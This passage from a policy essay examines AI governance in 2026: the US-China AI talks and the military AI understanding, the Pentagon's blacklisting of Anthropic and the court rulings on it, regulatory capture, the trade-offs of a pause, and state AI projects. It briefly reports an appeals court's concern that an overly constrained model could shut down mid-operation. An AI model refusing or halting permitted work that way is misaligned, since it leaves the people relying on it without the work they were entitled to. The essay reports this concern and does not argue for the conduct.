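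France then produced its own declaration, which six governments, ten companies and several civil society groups signed in Paris on November 9. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) makes the clearest official case for cooperation, stating that "No actor, be it a State, a company or an international organization," can manage all the risks alone. The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also accepted independent evaluation overseen by national authorities.

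This supports the weak version of the argument, that companies can't manage the danger alone. It also counts against the view that governments could manage it without the companies. But the declaration sets no limit on capability and no penalty for breaking a promise, and the list of governments is very short.

Britain is planning a broader agreement. On November 30, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try because the United States and China both belong to it. But its declarations aren't binding, and because it works by consensus, either country could keep out any commitment it didn't want to make.

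### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which describe the substance in almost the same words. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI" dialogue. Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean the talks are only about systems smarter than humans. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence".

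The People's Daily article *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), an official account of the conversation, reports that Xi urged the two countries to use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other," which sounds like a complaint about chip export controls. Xi also said they should keep AI under human control, and Trump reportedly stressed the importance of continuing to talk.

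Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that he said could hold back AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump said they had agreed that some guardrails were needed but did not say what those were.

The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent made the most specific claim. He said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also described the agreement as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much narrower, since it would allow a drone to choose its own target in a small battle. No written statement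 from the talks contains either version, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

An agreement that only one side describes warrants some caution. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the White House said he and Xi had confirmed a shared goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons. Chinese statements did not affirm this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. The understanding on military AI is more plausible because it extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

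| Text | United States | China | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, September | Not signed | Not signed | Mandatory testing, possible new institution |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed | Talks and reports of incidents |
| Paris declaration, November | Not signed | Not signed | Common evaluations, independent checks |
| Military AI understanding, November | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not confirmed in writing | Human involvement in at least major operations |
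| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Undecided | Undecided | Human control, disclosure, independent checks |

So far, the United States and China have stayed out of the most demanding texts. What they have agreed to would barely change what either does.

### What each government wants

The American government has reasonable grounds to be cautious. The United States has the best models and most of the computing power, so it would give up more than any other country under a cap. Its officials doubt that a rival would comply, and they expect AI to bring large economic and military benefits. Bessent argues that staying ahead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are using for cyberattacks. He does not think that trying to stay ahead prevents cooperation on keeping weapons under human control.

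China's public position is more favorable to international rules, but it also serves China's interests. A country that is behind gains from an agreement that slows the leader, and would gain even more from an end to export controls. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened those controls again, including on overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Chinese leaders have reason to distrust a partner that is trying to hold them back. But China does not offer to limit its own models in any of its official accounts of these talks.

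China's support for open-source models is another obstacle. These models let poorer countries use AI without depending on American companies, and help Chinese firms win users abroad. But the most natural bargain between the two countries would restrict the release of open-weight models with dangerous abilities, so China would have to give up part of a policy it promotes at the UN.

After the May summit, scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising." China has previously accepted a limit that left it behind the United States. It signed the complete ban on nuclear tests in 1996 after carrying out 45, when the United States had carried out more than 1,000. That is encouraging for an AI treaty, though China already had a working nuclear deterrent and has never ratified the ban.

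### Whether a promise would last

Even a sincere American president has trouble making a lasting promise. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999. A president can make a political agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump did with the Iran deal. Chinese negotiators know this and will probably demand something in return early on.

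Americans have similar doubts about China. In 2015, Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security firms then saw fewer Chinese break-ins, although the decline had started earlier, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The agreement had no inspectors or agreed penalties. The threat of American sanctions seems to have persuaded Xi to agree, and that threat faded.

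### Two countries, a club or everyone

A deal between the United States and China would cover nearly all of the leading developers, and each country could punish cheating by resuming the race. It would also be the quickest to negotiate. But other countries would have no say in it, and as training costs fell, developers elsewhere could overtake those in the United States and China that were holding back. The two countries would also need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to help control the supply of chips.

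A club would include more countries but keep out those that refused its rules. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. They think ordinary arms control can't work for AI because its military and civilian uses are so similar that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. The cartel would instead make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example with verifiable watermarks or different hardware. Companies would join because governments would pay more for products that met the standard and keep other products out of valuable markets.

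This is a clever way to give companies a stake in the rules, and it could make war by miscalculation less likely. It would do less to prevent loss of control, since a civilian laboratory could build a correctly labeled system that was still uncontrollable. A club without China would also be what Fu warned against, and China might respond by organizing a rival one. So the club has to include China from the start or offer terms China would want to accept.

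A universal treaty would be the fairest and would leave the fewest gaps. It would also take the longest to agree, and negotiators might have to weaken it until every government could accept it. Wide membership matters a lot for preventing misuse, because one country with weak safeguards could endanger the rest. It matters much less for preventing loss of control, as long as only a few countries can train the most capable models.

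These options can follow one another. The superpowers wrote identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then invited everyone else to join. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, because it had no effective verification and France, China and several countries with active weapons programs refused to join. China had called the treaty a plot by the superpowers to keep their monopoly, but joined in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. An AI agreement could grow the same way, though there may not be that long to persuade the last important country to join.

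### What would show that they mean it

A government that doesn't intend to limit AI can still endorse human control. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a government would accept real limits. If a willing government would endorse human control with 95% probability and an unwilling one with 80%, an endorsement should raise the observer's estimate only to about 23%. Suppose instead that the government lets foreign inspectors into one of its large data centers, which a willing government would do with 50% probability and an unwilling one with 2%. The estimate should then rise from 20% to about 86%.

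Officials could soon provide some evidence fairly easily. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami and could publish a single text on military AI that both governments sign. Either government could also use the new channel to report an embarrassing incident before journalists discovered it. A first report from China would be especially informative, because the incidents disclosed so far have mostly come from American companies.

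Joint work on verification would be much better evidence that a government is serious. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at their own test sites, and two years later they ratified two treaties limiting the size of underground tests. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test inspection equipment on a data center in each country. The tests would reveal some secrets, so a government that wasn't serious would avoid them.

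The most convincing step would be temporary restraint that the other side could match. In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and the test ban followed within two months. An American president could postpone one very large training run and offer to extend the delay if China registered its largest data centers and let inspectors visit them. China could also make the first offer, for example by withholding a dangerous open-weight model and asking for a limit on American models in return. Either government would need the legal power to stop its companies, so a law granting that power would be a useful sign even before talks began.

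## What could go wrong if governments take charge?

A government with the legal power to stop an AI company could also use that power to get the company's models for its own weapons or police, or to punish the company for criticizing it. In a 2026 dispute of this kind in the United States, the company wanted limits on military AI and the government refused them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use its model, Claude, for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude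 was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance lawmakers had never considered, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he didn't, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier as a security threat. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

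Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It has won one case and lost the other:

| | Federal court in San Francisco, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a security risk? | No, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar AI models | Yes, because Anthropic shapes what each new version of Claude will do |
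| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down one designation and the wider bans | Upheld the other designation, by two votes to one |

The appeals court held that good intentions were no defense, because the legal definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive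 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

The government has a serious argument that elected leaders should decide how their country fights, and Anthropic itself says that "operational decision-making" is the military's job. The appeals court also worried that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by choosing another supplier, which the San Francisco judge agreed it was free to do. Instead, the government tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its other business.

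An agency that licensed frontier models could put similar pressure on a company, and would have more ways to do it, which is a good reason to be careful about who runs it. But the dispute is also evidence against relying on companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, so one company's refusal may not keep the military from getting what it wants. Anthropic's limits were also purely contractual, and the company couldn't see directly how the military used Claude. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups that filed a brief in the case, describe how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect. A lasting limit on what the government does with that data would have to come from Congress or the courts.

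### Concentrated power

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union and failed partly because soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a president who controlled it would need far fewer people to obey orders.

Giving control to an international body would make it harder for one country to dominate, but if that body ran the only superintelligence, nobody outside it would be strong enough to correct it. Even an inspection mission can be used for purposes outside its mandate. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN inspection mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government, which gave Iraq a legitimate complaint about inspections it already wanted to obstruct.

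However, power may also become concentrated without political control. Altman wrote in April that "a small handful of companies" could hold power by controlling superintelligence. A company that could overpower a country would be unelected and at least as hard to hold to account as a government. A ban that also covers governments, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would avoid this problem better than any plan in which somebody builds superintelligence. So the objection is much stronger against a government building superintelligence than against one banning it.

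### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Enforcing a ban might still require a lot of surveillance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for this in 2019, with what he called the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might by default destroy the civilization that discovers it. Nuclear weapons could have been like that if anyone could have made them from glass, metal and a battery.

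Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world changes how it governs itself. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of the argument, gives his definition of devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He thinks the world is exposed for three reasons. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing forbidden things, there is no reliable global authority to solve the worst problems between states, and human motives vary so much that somebody will want to cause destruction.

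Suppose that anyone could make such a weapon and that one person in 10 million would use it. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 800 attackers. If the police stopped 99% of them, eight would still succeed. To get the expected number below one, the police would have to stop more than 99.875%, which would probably require watching nearly everybody nearly all the time. In Bostrom's extreme illustration, everyone wears a monitoring device called a "freedom tag," which would be an extremely useful tool for a dictator.

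Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, but this objection is weak if a few people are enough to cause one. It also questions whether technological development has to continue. This is a better objection, because a society that never develops a dangerous weapon doesn't need to watch everyone to prevent its use. Bostrom accepts that governments can sensibly avoid especially dangerous lines of research, though he thinks halting technology in general is hopeless.

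Regulating frontier AI does not yet require anything like this surveillance, because inspectors can monitor large data centers instead of people. Similarly, governments can screen DNA orders to obstruct a bioterrorist without listening to everyone's conversations. But a cap that had to last for decades could eventually require monitoring home computers. People who hate surveillance therefore have reason to support early limits, but also to fear that those limits will become permanent.

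### Rules that protect the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks had used the term for Amodei's November plan to regulate frontier AI. Sacks thinks developers are responsible for making their products safe and says of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He would rely on product liability instead of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

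Regulatory capture is a reasonable worry. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. The large company might be willing to pay that to get rid of the small one. Rules against dangerous open-weight models would also hurt some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's cheapest competitors.

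But a rule that helps a company can still be a good one, such as the compulsory screening that DNA manufacturers want. It helps to look at whom a proposal would hurt. The waiting period in Amodei's plan would hurt the leading companies most, including Anthropic. The exemption for small developers that he proposed in June would remove most of the paperwork problem.

Liability doesn't require a licensing agency that companies could capture, but it can't make a company pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Leaving the rules to the industry doesn't avoid capture either, because the companies would then be writing their own rules. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports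 that Altman told employees the labs would have to create it without the government. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation, but not by Anthropic and OpenAI. That seems a better response to the danger of capture than no regulation.

### Countries left out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb, but suppliers then restricted what they would sell. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed a group to control the trade. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty. Countries that had followed the rules had reason to question what they had gained by doing so.

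An AI agreement could be worse in this respect, because far more people want a capable AI model than want a reactor. If the United States and China froze AI at today's level, they would keep most of the chips, the best companies and a veto over the rules. Poorer countries would have to accept inspectors and might lose access to better open-weight models. Görgen complains that governments of the Global South are already left out while American companies and the US president decide who has authority over the models.

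The best reply is that these countries have even less control without an agreement. A disaster would reach them whether or not they had a say in decisions about AI, and American companies can already cut off foreign customers. An agreement could at least give them a vote and a guaranteed share of the benefits. But it would have to include both from the start, since countries that already have the technology have little reason to offer them later.

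### What a pause would cost

Restrictions on AI could also lead to deaths by delaying useful discoveries. Suppose a ten-year pause delays medical advances that would prevent 5 million of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. The pause would then lead to 50 million deaths. Suppose also that the disaster it is meant to prevent would kill all 8 billion people, and that the pause reduces the risk of that disaster by a quarter.

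| Chance of disaster without a pause | Lives the pause saves on average | Lives lost to delay | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 million | 50 million | 48 million lost |
| 1% | 20 million | 50 million | 30 million lost |
| 2.5% | 50 million | 50 million | None |
| 10% | 200 million | 50 million | 150 million saved |

The pause is worth it if the chance of disaster is above 2.5%. If the pause removed only a twentieth of the risk, the chance would have to be above 12.5%. If governments kept half of the medical benefits by allowing specialized AI for drug research, a chance above 1.25% would be enough. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will accept a pause at a much lower chance of disaster.

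The size of the disaster matters just as much. If AI could kill at most 80 million people, this pause would save at most 20 million lives, so it would not be worthwhile even if the disaster were certain. A pause that let a more reckless country take the lead could also increase the risk while delaying the medicine.

Nobody knows any of these inputs precisely. People who put the chance of disaster at 10% and people who put it at 0.1% can agree on all the arithmetic and still want opposite policies. A restriction may also outlast its purpose, because the chance of disaster can change. If researchers learned to control superintelligence, that chance might drop from 10% to 0.1%, and a pause that had been saving lives would start to cause more deaths than it prevented. The officials who run the pause may be slow to notice, since their jobs depend on it.

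### State projects

Some people want governments to build advanced AI themselves. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Others want to use CERN, the European physics laboratory that twelve countries founded in 1954, as the model.

| Project | Dangers it could reduce | Dangers it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalization, in which a government takes over its AI companies | Racing between those companies, and misuse through public releases | Domestic abuse of power, and a more frightened rival |
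| A Manhattan-style program, in which a government starts a secret crash project | Theft of models, and dependence on companies | An arms race between states, and accidents that outsiders never learn about |
| A joint laboratory, in which several countries build AI together | Racing and war between its members | Theft by members, and a monopoly if nobody else may compete |

Nationalizing AI companies would be hard in the United States. The Constitution requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes, and Görgen reports that Anthropic alone was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

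Nationalization might not reduce the danger of a race much, either. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two governments at the maximum enmity of 1, because the product is 2 in both cases. Nationalization helps only if it reduces the number of teams by a larger factor than it increases their enmity.

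Government scientists are not necessarily more careful than companies. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a bomb test in the Pacific to release about 6 megatons of energy, or 8 at most. The bomb released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not add to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A state project can also continue after the original reason for it is gone. The Manhattan Project began from fear of a German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left after learning in late 1944 that Germany was not close to building one, but almost everyone else stayed.

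A joint laboratory is more attractive because its members would share both the system and the control of it. CERN's founding agreement excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. The ban on military work would suit AI well, but the publication rule would not, because a published method for building a dangerous model would help anyone who wanted to misuse it. An AI laboratory would also do little about a race unless other laboratories stopped competing, which CERN doesn't require. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis therefore proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. That would end the race if everyone complied, but it would create the single powerful body that critics of concentrated power fear.

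### Limiting the regulators

Governments could reduce several of these dangers by giving an AI authority a narrow job. It could count chips and inspect large training runs without any right to read users' conversations or decide which political opinions a model may express. The spying in Iraq suggests that member governments should also forbid inspectors from passing on unrelated information. The job is harder to keep narrow if the agreement also bans research, because inspectors then need to know what scientists are thinking about.

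If a power has an expiry date, lawmakers must vote to keep it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave the government a temporary power to demand business records, and renewed it several times. The government secretly used it to collect records of a huge number of Americans' phone calls, which the public learned only when Edward Snowden leaked the evidence in 2013. Congress banned the bulk collection in 2015 and let the power lapse in 2020. The expiry date eventually worked, but only after the leak, so an AI law should also require the authority to publish what it does. An international limit carries the opposite risk, since it could expire while the danger remains.

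Splitting authority would address the kind of conflict that Anthropic ran into. One American agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress voted in 1974 to abolish it and give safety regulation to a separate commission. The agency that decides whether an AI model is safe should likewise not answer to the military that wants to buy it, and a company should be able to appeal to a court. Courts can be slow, though, and the appeals case is still unresolved nine months after the ban on Anthropic.

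The nuclear fuel bank that the IAEA keeps in Kazakhstan is a useful example for reassuring countries that worry about losing access to advanced AI. A country that can't buy reactor fuel elsewhere can apply to the bank, which weakens the argument that every country needs its own enrichment plant. An AI agreement could guarantee members the use of capable models on supervised computers without handing over the models themselves. No single supplier should be able to switch off that access, because the guarantee would have to survive political quarrels.

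Finally, governments can make the companies' own safety standards compulsory. Steam boilers used to explode often, and an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905. A society of mechanical engineers wrote a code for boilers, and many states made it law, which added a penalty for ignoring the engineers' knowledge. But people connected with a dominant manufacturer later used their positions in the society to suggest that a competitor's safety device broke the code, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable. A regulator that adopts the AI companies' tests should therefore let smaller rivals and independent scientists challenge those tests.
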